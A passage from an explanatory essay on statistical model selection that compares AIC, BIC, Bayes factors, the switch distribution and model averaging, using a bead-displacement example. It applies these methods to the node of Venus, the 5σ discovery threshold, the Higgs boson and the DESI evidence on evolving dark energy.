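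The difference matters more when there are many candidate parameters. *Model selection for stochastic dynamics* (2025), which selects terms for equations of random motion, points out that the 16% is AIC's chance of keeping a single irrelevant term. With ten irrelevant terms whose estimates are independent, AIC keeps at least one of them 82% of the time at any sample size, while BIC does so 2.4% of the time with 10,000 observations.

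Strong consistency is a stricter requirement that the rule eventually settle permanently on the right model as one series of measurements continues. If H0 is true, the largest excursions of z grow like √(2 log log n), so z keeps crossing any fixed threshold. *Consistency of the Bayesian Information Criterion for Model Selection* (2026) finds the same rate in factor analysis, which explains the correlations among many measured variables by a few hidden ones. Unnecessary factors raise the log likelihood by an amount of order log log n at most, which BIC's penalty outgrows and AIC's does not. A penalty of slightly more than log log n per parameter is enough, and Hannan and Quinn published a criterion with such a penalty in 1979.

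### The price of consistency

Suppose the experimenter estimates the displacement as x̄ if her rule selects H1 and as zero if it selects H0. The table gives the average squared error of this estimate, in units of σ²/n. Always using x̄ would give an error of 1.

| Rule | n | Error if the bead did not move | Largest error for any displacement | Displacement with the largest error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
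| AIC | any | 0.57 | 1.65 | 1.9 standard errors |
| BIC | 100 | 0.20 | 2.82 | 0.23σ (2.3 standard errors) |
| BIC | 10,000 | 0.027 | 5.16 | 0.029σ (2.9 standard errors) |
| BIC | 1,000,000 | 0.003 | 7.71 | 0.0034σ (3.4 standard errors) |

BIC is much more accurate than AIC if the bead did not move, but its worst error grows roughly in proportion to log n, while AIC's stays at 1.65.

The losses come from displacements just below BIC's threshold, as a formula in van der Pas and Grünwald (2014), *Almost the Best of Three Worlds*, shows. Selecting H0 when the bead has moved adds the squared displacement to the error, so the expected loss is the squared displacement times the probability of missing it. Missing a tiny displacement adds little error, and BIC hardly ever misses a large one. With 10,000 measurements and a displacement of 2.9 standard errors, BIC selects H0 about 55% of the time, and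 these misses account for 4.7 of the total error of 5.16. AIC misses the same displacement only 7% of the time. For displacements below about 1.1 standard errors, BIC gives a more accurate estimate than AIC.

The worst displacement shrinks as n grows, so any given bead eventually leaves the bad range. After 100,000 measurements, a displacement of 0.029σ is nine standard errors, and BIC almost never misses it. BIC is therefore efficient for every fixed displacement, although its worst-case error keeps growing. Yang (2008), in *On Improving Traditional Model Selection Methods*, tested this in simulations with 25 to 1,000 points scattered around a line, with slopes from 0 to 1. He found that BIC predicted less well than its theoretical efficiency suggested, and warned against relying on results that hold only for one fixed truth at a time.

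### Shao's two cases

Whether a rule is efficient depends on how many candidate models are correct. A model is correct if some value of its parameters reproduces the true distribution. *An Asymptotic Theory for Linear Model Selection* (Shao, 1997) divides selection rules for regression into three classes. Rules in one class work in large samples if there is a correct model of fixed size, rules in another work if there is none, and the third class is a compromise.

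LaMont and Wiggins describe the two situations in more detail. In the first, at most one candidate model is correct. AIC is efficient here, but rules with a heavier penalty may not be. In the second, the smallest correct model is a special case of larger candidates, so they are correct too. Chance fluctuations make AIC select an unnecessarily large model with a probability that does not go to zero as the sample grows, so efficiency requires a penalty that grows without limit.

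If the bead moved, only H1 is correct. If it did not, both hypotheses are correct, because H1 allows a displacement of zero. In that case, H0 estimates the displacement without error, so AIC is inefficient whenever it selects H1.

If the true curve is smooth but not flat, no histogram is the correct model, so it helps to use more and narrower bars as data accumulate. Van Erven and colleagues discuss a rule that sets the number of bars to the cube root of the number of observations, which gives 10 bars for 1,000 observations and 100 for a million. For a broad class of smooth curves, no other rule's worst-case error shrinks faster. But if the true curve is flat, the rule still uses 100 bars for a million observations when one would be enough.

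### Yang's theorem

Yang (2005), in *Can the strengths of AIC and BIC be shared?*, proved that no rule can be both consistent, like BIC, and minimax-rate optimal, like AIC. A rule is minimax-rate optimal if its worst-case error shrinks as fast as that of the best possible estimator. With a fixed number of parameters, that rate is 1/n. Yang showed that n times the worst-case error of any consistent rule goes to infinity, so the error shrinks more slowly than 1/n.

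*Can the Strengths of AIC and BIC Be Shared?* (Kim, 2017) gives the conditions and the proof. The candidates are linear regression models with normal errors, one of which is a special case of another. The extra term in the larger model must not vanish as observations accumulate, and the smaller model must be the right choice for at least one possible truth. The bead problem meets all these conditions.

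We can follow the proof with the bead. A consistent rule's rate of false selection tends to zero. Neyman and Pearson's result implies that, among rules with the same rate of false selection, none detects positive displacements more often than the rule that selects H1 when z exceeds some threshold h. As that rate falls to zero, h grows without limit. If the true displacement is h/2 standard errors, even this rule will almost always miss it, and each miss gives a squared error of h²/4 in units of σ²/n, which also grows without limit. For example, a rule that selects H1 for one unmoved bead in a million must have a worst-case error of at least 5.6 in these units.

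Yang later showed that if the probability of false selection is q, the worst-case squared error is at least of order (−log q)/n. Making false selection rarer therefore raises this lower bound.

*Modifications of the BIC for order selection in finite mixture models* (2025) proves that the conflict also arises outside regression, when deciding whether data come from one population or a mixture of two. Sufficiently large AIC-like penalties achieve the best possible worst-case rate, but penalties that guarantee consistency do not. Kim also describes a theorem by Leeb and Pötscher (2008) about any estimator that reliably sets truly zero coefficients to zero, whether or not it uses a selection rule. In a simulation with eight coefficients and between 60 and 960 observations, the largest relative errors of one such estimator increased with the sample size.

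Efficiency is easier to combine with consistency, because it concerns one fixed truth at a time. For this reason, *Model Selection Techniques* (2018) treats the two combinations as separate questions. Yang lets AIC and BIC each select a model, then chooses between the two by cross-validation. Both the training and test parts of the data must grow, and the test part must be much larger. Under certain conditions, the result is efficient whether or not a candidate is correct. Yang notes that no rule with a fixed formula for the penalty per parameter can achieve this.

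### The switch distribution

Van Erven and colleagues tried to reduce the conflict by avoiding the catch-up phenomenon, in which H1's poor early predictions keep counting against it. Their switch distribution allows for a change of model partway through the data. To evaluate H1, it predicts with H0 up to some measurement t and with H1 from then on. H1's predictions still use all the earlier measurements. For a given t, the evidence in favour of H1 is

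BF10 after n measurements / BF10 after t − 1 measurements.

The best t is unknown, so the method averages this ratio over a prior for t and selects H1 if the average is above 1. In van der Pas and Grünwald's version, t is a power of two, and t = 2^i can have prior weight 1/[(i + 1)(i + 2)].

Switching models hardly helps with a bead displaced by 0.05σ, because H1 was typically behind by only a factor of 7.4 at n = 400, while a switch at the 512th measurement has a prior weight of 1/110. It helps far more with the text of *The Picture of Dorian Gray*, where the more complex model fell 40,000 bits behind. Under the same prior, the penalty for a switch after about 131,000 characters is less than 9 bits.

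Van Erven and colleagues proved that the method is consistent under conditions only slightly stronger than those for Bayes factors. Van der Pas and Grünwald proved that its worst-case error is of order (log log n)/n when it chooses between two nested models from a large family that includes the normal distribution. This rate is better than BIC's (log n)/n and only slightly worse than AIC's 1/n, because log log n is just 2.6 even for a million observations.

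If H0 is a single distribution, the switch distribution also shares the Bayes factor's protection against repeated testing. It wrongly rejected H0 at some point in 1.5% of 1,000 simulated data sets of up to 10,000 observations, well within the 5% limit. When H0 left the mean unknown and the true mean was far from the centre of the prior, the protection failed and false rejections rose to about 15%. The result also depends on the order of the data, which is awkward if the order has no meaning.

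The original paper by van Erven and colleagues claimed to resolve the conflict between AIC and BIC. This seems to contradict Yang's result, but the two use different measures of error. Van Erven and colleagues fix the truth and add up the prediction errors at all sample sizes up to n. A given displacement is hard to detect only over a limited range of sample sizes, so it adds a limited amount to the total. Yang considers one sample size at a time and lets the worst displacement change with n. Van Erven and colleagues suspected that this difference explains why both results can hold, but had no proof. Van der Pas and Grünwald's later theorem uses Yang's kind of error and is consistent with his result, since log log n goes to infinity, though slowly.

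### Averaging instead of choosing

An experimenter who only needs an estimate doesn't have to select a model. Bayesian model averaging weights each model's estimate by its posterior probability. With 10,000 measurements, z = 1.96, τ = σ and even prior odds, H1 has a posterior probability of 6.4%, so the averaged estimate is 6.4% of the sample mean, or 0.00125σ. Selecting a model by AIC would give 0.0196σ, and selecting by BIC would give zero.

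If a Bayesian starts from even odds and predicts the data one at a time by averaging the two models' predictions, the total log loss is at most one bit more than the better model's, whatever the data. But Yang proved that his theorem also applies to averaging. In a large sample, H1 has a low posterior probability when the displacement is two or three standard errors, so averaging still pulls the estimate close to zero. For the bead with 10,000 measurements, the worst-case error of the averaged estimate is about 4.0 in units of σ²/n, which is lower than BIC's 5.16 but well above AIC's 1.65.

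Van Erven and colleagues point out that anyone who believes the priors must give a probability of at most one in 2⁴⁰⁰⁰⁰ to the switch distribution beating the average by 40,000 bits, yet it did so on the novel. Some Bayesians replied that the models and priors were bad and should be replaced. Van Erven and colleagues agree that better models are preferable, but argue that people often have to work with imperfect ones and should use them as well as possible. The example shows that the priors were wrong, but a researcher may not discover this until they have made many poor predictions.

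The weights can also come from each model's past forecasting errors. Yang tested such a method on monthly sales of new houses in the United States from 1987 to 1995, using the last 20 months to assess the forecasts. Its average squared error was 12.5, compared with 18.7 for the model selected by AIC, 17.4 for the one selected by BIC and 16.8 for the one selected by Hannan and Quinn's criterion. Twenty forecasts of one series are limited evidence, but they show that combining models can reduce error more than switching criteria does.

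### Simulation comparisons

Simulations mostly show the trade-off that the theory predicts. Van der Pas and Grünwald generated 1,000 data sets of 2,500 observations each and used each rule to choose between a model with variance 1 and a model with unknown variance. BIC was the first to settle on the simpler model when the variance was 1, but it was the least likely to detect a variance other than 1. AIC was the most likely to detect one. The Hannan-Quinn and switch criteria fell in between.

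*What is in the model?* (2025) compared AIC and BIC for choosing variables, combined with several ways of searching the possible models. As the sample grew, BIC with a thorough search identified exactly the right set of variables most often. The study recommends BIC, but it mainly measures whether a method finds the true model, which favours a consistent rule such as BIC.

*Statistical inference after variable selection in Cox models* (2026) measured both aims in simulated survival data. Rules like AIC most often gave the most accurate predictions, but they selected much larger models in which a smaller share of the variables had a real effect, especially when there were 50 candidate variables. Rules like BIC selected smaller models with a higher share of real effects, and their predictions were only modestly worse.

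*Parametric or nonparametric?* (2012) found that AIC gave much better estimates than BIC for some true models with finitely many parameters, and that BIC could give much better estimates for one with infinitely many. The better choice depends on whether a small model stands out clearly at the available sample size. If the true model has many terms but only two are large enough to detect, BIC may do well by leaving out the rest.

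### Which case is realistic?

LaMont and Wiggins make three objections to choosing BIC for its consistency. The first is that Shao's second case is "unlikely to ever hold", because nature is too complicated for a finite model to be exactly true. They consider the first case, where AIC's guarantees apply, far more likely.

Van Erven and colleagues reply that scientists often want to know whether one quantity depends on another at all, and that sometimes it does not. Van der Pas and Grünwald give extrasensory perception and genetic linkage as examples where the null hypothesis can be exactly right. For that, the extra parameter must be zero, but the rest of the model need not be true in every detail. Even then, uncontrolled bias in a very large sample can hide the fact that the parameter is zero.

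The second objection is that consistency does not require a penalty of order log n. LaMont and Wiggins note that a penalty of order log log n would be just as acceptable. The Hannan-Quinn criterion is consistent with such a penalty. When its penalty is just above log log n, its threshold on z for 10,000 measurements is 2.11, compared with BIC's 3.03, and its worst-case error is about 2.7 instead of 5.16. Van der Pas and Grünwald add that a still smaller penalty, of order log log log n, is consistent but not strongly consistent. A Bayesian can answer that the log n comes from averaging over a fixed prior, and also from minimizing the average of the two error rates under that prior, rather than from a demand for consistency, but the strength of this answer depends on how good the prior is.

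Their third objection is that consistency doesn't establish how much data is enough, and an experimenter can't tell whether her sample is large enough to reveal the true model. If it isn't, LaMont and Wiggins expect AIC to do better. For the bead, this is true when the displacement is a few standard errors, but below about one standard error BIC's estimate is more accurate. Van der Pas and Grünwald accept that consistency alone guarantees little at a given sample size, and recommend comparing the two error rates directly.

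Defenders of Bayes factors also care about how strongly data can support a hypothesis. Jeffreys wanted evidence for a true law to keep accumulating, whereas AIC can favor H0 by at most one unit of log likelihood per extra parameter. Suppose a geneticist uses data from 10,000 people to test 10,000 genetic variants that have no effect on a disease. AIC will select an effect for about 1,600 of them, and recruiting more people will not reduce that number. BIC will select about 24, and fewer in a larger sample. AIC's list is nearly useless for finding out which variants matter, but each false effect does little harm to prediction by itself, because its estimate is only a few standard errors from zero.

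## Has the conflict changed a conclusion in science?

Jeffreys wrote in 1937 that he had only once seen his test and the usual one lead to opposite conclusions from the same data. Cosmologists are now arguing over a much bigger case, in which the choice of method partly determines whether the data count as evidence that dark energy changes with time.

### The node of Venus

The node of Venus, the point where the planet's orbit crosses the plane of the Earth's orbit, drifts slowly. In the 1930s the observed drift differed from the predicted one by 3.5 standard errors. A real difference would have contradicted Einstein's law of gravitation. Jeffreys put the probability of such a large chance deviation at about 0.0004, so by the usual rule the difference counted as real. But the estimate came from 12,319 observations, and Wagenmakers and Ly report that his Bayes factor was about 6 in favour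 of no excess drift.

That figure is puzzling, because Jeffreys's standard formula gives the opposite verdict:

√(2n/π) · exp(−z²/2) = 88.6 × 0.0022 = 0.19.

This is about 5 to 1 in favour of a real excess. The table of critical ratios in his 1936 article agrees with the formula. With this many observations, it implies that anything above about 3.0 standard errors supports the new parameter.

A wider prior could explain the difference. The standard formula is equivalent to a range of possible values 2σ wide, and a Bayes factor of 6 would need a range of about 62σ. Jeffreys said that the critical ratio depends on the range of possible values as well as on n, so he may have taken a range from astronomy. But the passages on Venus that Wagenmakers and Ly quote don't give one. His only real case of disagreement therefore depends on a prior range that he left unstated.

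The astronomer Arthur Eddington also dismissed the excess, for a different reason. The drift was one of 15 quantities that astronomers had compared with prediction, and the chance that at least one of 15 deviates by 3.5 standard errors is 0.006. Jeffreys asked Fisher whether any other statistician had ever accepted a deviation beyond the 1% limit as random at sight. Fisher replied that he would defer to Eddington on astronomy, especially since Jeffreys's test agreed. But he added that 0.006 was "amply small enough to claim significance" and that people would use it with confidence if anyone had a theory that required such a deviation.

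Eddington's argument also works with the standard formula. If we expect about one of the 15 quantities to be anomalous, the prior odds against an excess in this one are 14 to 1. Multiplying these odds by 0.19 leaves 2.7 to 1 against an excess. Jeffreys told Fisher that there was "not much to spare", and nobody in the exchange proposed giving up Einstein's law.

### Why particle physicists require five standard errors

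Particle physicists conventionally claim a discovery only when a result is at least five standard errors (5σ) from the null hypothesis. That threshold corresponds to a one-sided p-value of 2.9 × 10⁻⁷, or about one false alarm in 3.5 million tests of true null hypotheses. With a threshold of three standard errors, the rate would be one in 740. Physicists look for new effects in many places, and Cousins notes that hundreds of searches have failed to reject the Standard Model. With the lower threshold, they would have claimed false discoveries fairly often, even if their detectors were perfectly calibrated.

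The high threshold also makes a Lindley conflict less likely. At five standard errors, the best-fitting effect makes the data about 270,000 times as probable as no effect does. Cousins points out that the Occam factor would have to be smaller than one in 270,000 for the Bayes factor to favor no effect. For the bead with τ = σ, that would take more than 70 billion measurements.

In the search for the forbidden kaon decay, the prior was about 10,000 standard errors wide. With a prior confined to positive rates, a result of 4.1 standard errors would give a Bayes factor of 1, favouring neither hypothesis, and a result of five would favour a new force by 54 to 1. Cousins had given such a force a probability of only about 1%, which a result of five standard errors would have raised to about 35% and a result of six to 99%.

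A fixed threshold doesn't adapt to the width of the prior. If the prior were only 100 standard errors wide, the Bayes factor would be neutral at 2.8 standard errors. Physicists would also find it hard to use a threshold that rises with n, because an analysis combines many samples, including those used to calibrate the detector, and often has no obvious n. Ong, Yallup and Handley, whose work on dark energy is discussed below, regard 5σ as a practical version of a raised threshold. It does work as one, but physicists apply it to searches with very different priors.

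### The Higgs boson

On 4 July 2012 two teams at the CERN laboratory, ATLAS and CMS, announced a new particle that looked like the Higgs boson. ATLAS had reached five standard errors. CMS had reached five with a similar combination of decay types, and 4.9 when it included others.

The null hypothesis was the Standard Model without a Higgs boson. Cousins calls this an artificial null, because the Standard Model gives infinite answers without the particle. Some physicists did think an unknown theory might replace it, so the null was not completely implausible. Cousins thinks an important reason for the high threshold was how damaging it would have been to announce a false discovery after such a long and famous search.

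The Standard Model also predicted how strong the signal should be, so a Bayesian would not need to spread the prior over a wide range of strengths. If the observed strength matches the prediction, a result of five standard errors favours the Higgs by the full 270,000 to 1. The particle's mass was unknown, but even if the data could distinguish a hundred equally plausible masses, the factor would still be 2,700 to 1, so the two methods agree.

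Cousins gives two similar examples, the production of single top quarks and the rare decay of a B_s particle into two muons. In both cases, physicists rejected the null hypothesis that the rate was zero, but few had believed it, and they were mainly interested in the measured rate. A conflict needs a plausible null and a vague alternative, and these searches had neither.

### Evolving dark energy

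Dark energy is the name for whatever is making the universe expand faster and faster. In the standard model of cosmology, called ΛCDM, its density never changes. Cosmologists describe it by the ratio of its pressure to its density, w, which is exactly −1 in ΛCDM. The usual way to let it evolve is to write

w = w₀ + w_a(1 − a),

where a is the size of the universe relative to today. The parameter w₀ is the present value of w, and w_a describes how w differed in the past. ΛCDM is the special case w₀ = −1 and w_a = 0, so it plays the part of H0, and the model with both parameters free plays the part of H1.

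The Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI) maps millions of galaxies. Sound waves in the early universe left galaxies slightly more likely to be a certain distance apart, and cosmologists use this distance as a ruler to measure how the universe has expanded. In 2025 the DESI collaboration combined its second data release, DR2, with measurements of the cosmic microwave background (CMB), the oldest light in the universe. It then added one of several supernova catalogues, since a supernova's brightness indicates its distance.

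The collaboration reported how much freeing the two parameters reduced χ², a measure of misfit. This reduction is twice the gain in log likelihood. If ΛCDM is true, the p-value for two extra parameters is approximately exp(−reduction/2). For DESI and the CMB, the reduction was 12.5, so p = 0.0019, equivalent to z = 3.1 for a single parameter.

*The Bayesian view of DESI DR2 with unimpeded* (Ong, Yallup and Handley, 2026) reports Bayes factors for the same combinations. The table gives the results. A positive logarithm favours evolving dark energy.

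| Data | Reduction in χ² | Equivalent z | Log Bayes factor | Odds from an even start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DESI + CMB | 12.5 | 3.1 | −0.57 | 1.8 to 1 for ΛCDM |
| DESI + CMB + Pantheon+ supernovae | 10.7 | 2.8 | −1.70 | 5.5 to 1 for ΛCDM |
| DESI + CMB + Union3 supernovae | 17.4 | 3.8 | +1.37 | 3.9 to 1 for evolution |
| DESI + CMB + DES-SN5YR supernovae | 21.0 | 4.2 | +3.32 | 28 to 1 for evolution |

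The two methods disagree about the first two rows. In the first, the Bayes factor is close to 1, and which model it favours depends on how the CMB data are analysed. With another standard likelihood for the same satellite's data, the log Bayes factor is +0.48, or 1.6 to 1 in favour of evolution. The conflict is clearer with Pantheon+, where p = 0.005 but the data raise the odds of ΛCDM against its rival more than fivefold.

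Ong and colleagues call this an instance of the Lindley paradox. Their companion letter, *A Bayesian Perspective on Evidence for Evolving Dark Energy* (2026), instead describes the discrepancy as so large that it "cannot reasonably be ascribed to philosophical distinctions". The figures support the Lindley paradox explanation. Subtracting each log Bayes factor from the gain in log likelihood leaves a penalty of between 6.8 and 7.3 for the two parameters in all four rows. With these priors, the Bayes factor is therefore neutral when χ² falls by about 14, which corresponds to a z of 3.3. The first two combinations are below that threshold and the other two are above it.

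An inaccurate p-value does not explain the conflict either. Ong and colleagues simulated a million data sets under ΛCDM for DESI alone and found p = 0.066, compared with 0.093 from the usual approximation, so the approximation slightly understated the evidence against ΛCDM. They did not repeat the simulation for the larger combinations of data because it would take too much computing.

### Every method on one data set

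In the combination with Pantheon+, evolving dark energy raises the log likelihood by 5.35. AIC subtracts a penalty of 2 for the model's two extra parameters, leaving 3.35 in favor of evolving dark energy.

BIC's penalty is log n per parameter, where n is the number of observations, so it favours ΛCDM when n is more than about 210. Pantheon+ alone has more than 1,500 supernovae. BIC favours ΛCDM by 7 to 1 with n = 1,500, and by nearly 50 to 1 with n = 10,000. The right value of n is uncertain because a supernova, a DESI distance and a CMB measurement carry very different amounts of information about dark energy, but BIC favours ΛCDM for any reasonable count.

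In *No evidence for phantom crossing*, Dinda, Maartens and Saito (2026) used a compressed summary of the CMB data. They calculated the Bayes factor and the DIC, an information criterion that estimates the effective number of parameters from the posterior.

| Method | Result for DESI + CMB + Pantheon+ | Preferred model |
|---|---|---|
| Significance test | p = 0.005 | Evolving dark energy at the 5% level, but far short of a 5σ discovery |
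| AIC | 3.35 units of log likelihood | Evolving dark energy |
| DIC (Dinda and colleagues) | 1.9 units on the same scale | Evolving dark energy, weakly |
| BIC, n of at least 1,500 | 2.0 units or more | ΛCDM |
| Bayes factor (Ong and colleagues) | 5.5 to 1 | ΛCDM |

As in the bead example, the test, AIC and DIC favour the larger model, while BIC and the Bayes factor favour the smaller one. The larger model could predict similar data better, as AIC implies, even if the improvement came from a measurement error.

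Bayesian and frequentist methods do agree on the parameter estimates. Herold and Karwal (2025), in *Bayesian and frequentist perspectives agree on dynamical dark energy*, estimated w₀ and w_a both ways. For DESI, the CMB and Pantheon+, the Bayesian estimate of w₀ was −0.835 ± 0.055 and the frequentist estimate was −0.839 ± 0.054. For w_a, the estimates were about −0.60 and −0.58, each with an uncertainty of about 0.2. Across the dataset combinations they studied, the central values agreed to within 0.2 standard errors and the interval lengths to within 9%.

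Assuming the larger model, both schools put w₀ about three standard errors above −1. This doesn't mean they agree that dark energy evolves, although the paper's title could suggest that they do.

### Are the priors too wide?

Ong and colleagues let w₀ vary from −3 to 1 and w_a from −3 to 2. They took these ranges from the DESI collaboration, which had used them for estimation.

Dinda and colleagues tried five pairs of prior ranges for w₀ and w_a on the Pantheon+ combination. The narrowest pair, −1.6 to −0.4 for w₀ and −3 to 3 for w_a, gave a log Bayes factor of −1.3. The widest, −3 to 1 and −10 to 10, gave −3.8. The widest prior covers 11 times the area of the narrowest and raises the odds for ΛCDM by a factor of 12, much as Bartlett's result predicts. They conclude that the result is stable, since ΛCDM is favoured in all five cases. But the odds vary from 4 to 1 up to 45 to 1, and even the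 narrowest of these priors allows a wide range for w_a.

Other priors reverse the result. *An E-value Reanalysis of DESI's Dynamical Dark Energy Signal* (2026) averages the likelihood ratio over each of four priors, using DESI and a simplified version of the CMB data. The e-value in favour of evolution is 7.2 with the narrowest prior, then 2.2, 0.91, and 0.091 with the ranges that Ong and colleagues used. The same data therefore favour evolution by about 7 to 1 with the first prior and ΛCDM by about 11 to 1 with the last. A test at the 5% level requires an e-value of at least 20, so it would not reject ΛCDM with any of the four priors.

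The best argument against the wide prior ranges is that they don't come from a theory. Cosmologists use w₀ and w_a as a convenient summary of many possible kinds of dark energy. *Exploring the Evidence for Evolving Dark Energy with the Jeffreys prior* (Layton, Hall and Robertson, 2026) describes priors on such models as physically arbitrary unless a specific theory motivates them. A prior that is uniform in w₀ and w_a also becomes uneven if someone describes the same evolution with different parameters.

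Earlier data had already ruled out most of the range. The CMB and Pantheon+ alone give w₀ = −0.85 ± 0.10, according to Herold and Karwal. We can therefore use the earlier data to set the prior, as Gwen did with Tom's measurements. In Ong and colleagues' tables, the log Bayes factor is −4.50 for the CMB and Pantheon+ and −2.02 once DESI is included. The difference, +2.48, is the evidence from DESI alone when the earlier data set the priors for both models. It favours evolving dark energy by about 12 to 1.

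But the result depends on which data are used to train the models first. If DESI and the CMB are used, the log Bayes factor starts at +0.48, and adding the Pantheon+ supernovae lowers it to −2.02, a change that favours ΛCDM by about 12 to 1. DESI and the CMB together suggest a w₀ of about −0.4, and the supernovae do not support so large a departure from −1.

Another solution is to test a specific physical theory. In models called thawing quintessence, dark energy is a field that behaves like a constant for most of cosmic history and has only recently begun to change. Dinda and colleagues compared two such models with ΛCDM. The Pantheon+ combination favoured each of them over ΛCDM by about 3 to 1, but favoured ΛCDM over the general w₀ and w_a model by 18 to 1. They reasonably regard 3 to 1 as too weak to be evidence for evolution. Still, the result shows that a Bayes factor can count against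 the general model without counting against evolving dark energy as a whole.

Layton and colleagues found the opposite effect when they replaced the uniform prior with the Jeffreys prior, a supposedly neutral choice that gives more weight to parameter values where a small change would alter the data noticeably. The estimates of w₀ and w_a hardly changed, but the new prior strengthened existing preferences for ΛCDM and reversed the preference for combinations that had favoured evolution.

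Layton and colleagues call this the most conservative Bayesian analysis possible within the model. It may be too conservative, because the prior is largest where dark energy would have drastically changed the expansion of the early universe, far from the values that fit the data. They acknowledge that a Jeffreys prior for several parameters can put too much weight on such extremes, and that they had to choose limits at which to cut it off. Jeffreys himself used a different kind of prior for testing.

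Ong and colleagues defend the sensitivity to the prior as a "useful safeguard", because researchers then need stronger data before they claim a discovery. A stricter standard is sensible for a claim that would overturn the standard model of cosmology. But researchers can also set one by giving evolving dark energy a lower prior probability, which readers can see and change more easily than the limits on w_a.

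### The supernova recalibration

The test and the Bayes factor agreed on the strongest result in the table, which had a z of 4.2. Both favoured evolving dark energy when Ong and colleagues included the DES-SN5YR supernovae. The Bayes factor was weaker evidence than the p-value suggested, because it converted to an equivalent z of only 3.1 when they used the bound of Sellke, Bayarri and Berger.

The Dark Energy Survey then recalibrated its supernovae, using additional reference stars and a more flexible calibration model, to produce DES-Dovekie. With the same prior ranges, the log Bayes factor fell from +3.32 to −0.30. The odds went from 28 to 1 in favour of evolution to 1.3 to 1 in favour of ΛCDM, so the recalibration alone changed them by a factor of 37. According to Dinda and colleagues, the equivalent z fell from 4.2 to 3.2. The first value is well above the Bayes factor's break-even point,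 and the second is just below it.

A small calibration error can have a large effect because the supernovae must be comparable across billions of years. Turyshev (2026), in *Dark Energy After DESI DR2*, calculated the effect of an error of 0.02 magnitudes, or about 1% in distance, between nearby supernovae and those whose light left about five billion years ago. If w_a stayed fixed, the error would shift w₀ by about 0.09, which is more than its standard error of 0.055 in the Pantheon+ combination.

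Ong and colleagues found the problem by checking whether the data sets agreed with each other. If ΛCDM is true, DESI and the original DES supernovae disagreed by 2.95 standard errors, just above the threshold of 2.88 that they had set to allow for 248 such comparisons. The recalibration reduced the disagreement to 1.96. The evolving model could accommodate the disagreement with its two free parameters, so both the p-value and the Bayes factor favored it and neither revealed the problem.

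Ong and colleagues conclude that the earlier preference for evolution was spurious, but others still see some evidence for it in the recalibrated data. Layton and colleagues report that the Dark Energy Survey's own analysis gives odds of 5 to 1 in favour of evolution. That analysis used narrower priors and additional CMB data, so the priors alone do not explain why its result differs from the odds of 1.3 to 1 in favour of ΛCDM. Layton and colleagues also describe a newer catalogue, Unite, which combines the Pantheon+ and DES supernovae. It gives a z of 3.1 and weak Bayesian evidence for evolution.

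More data should settle the question, unless calibration errors dominate. If the best fit to DESI, the CMB and DES-Dovekie is correct, about 2.2 times as much information of the same kind would raise z from 3.2 to 5. The penalty for the two parameters would grow by only about 0.8, so even with the wide priors the Bayes factor would favour evolving dark energy by about 800 to 1.
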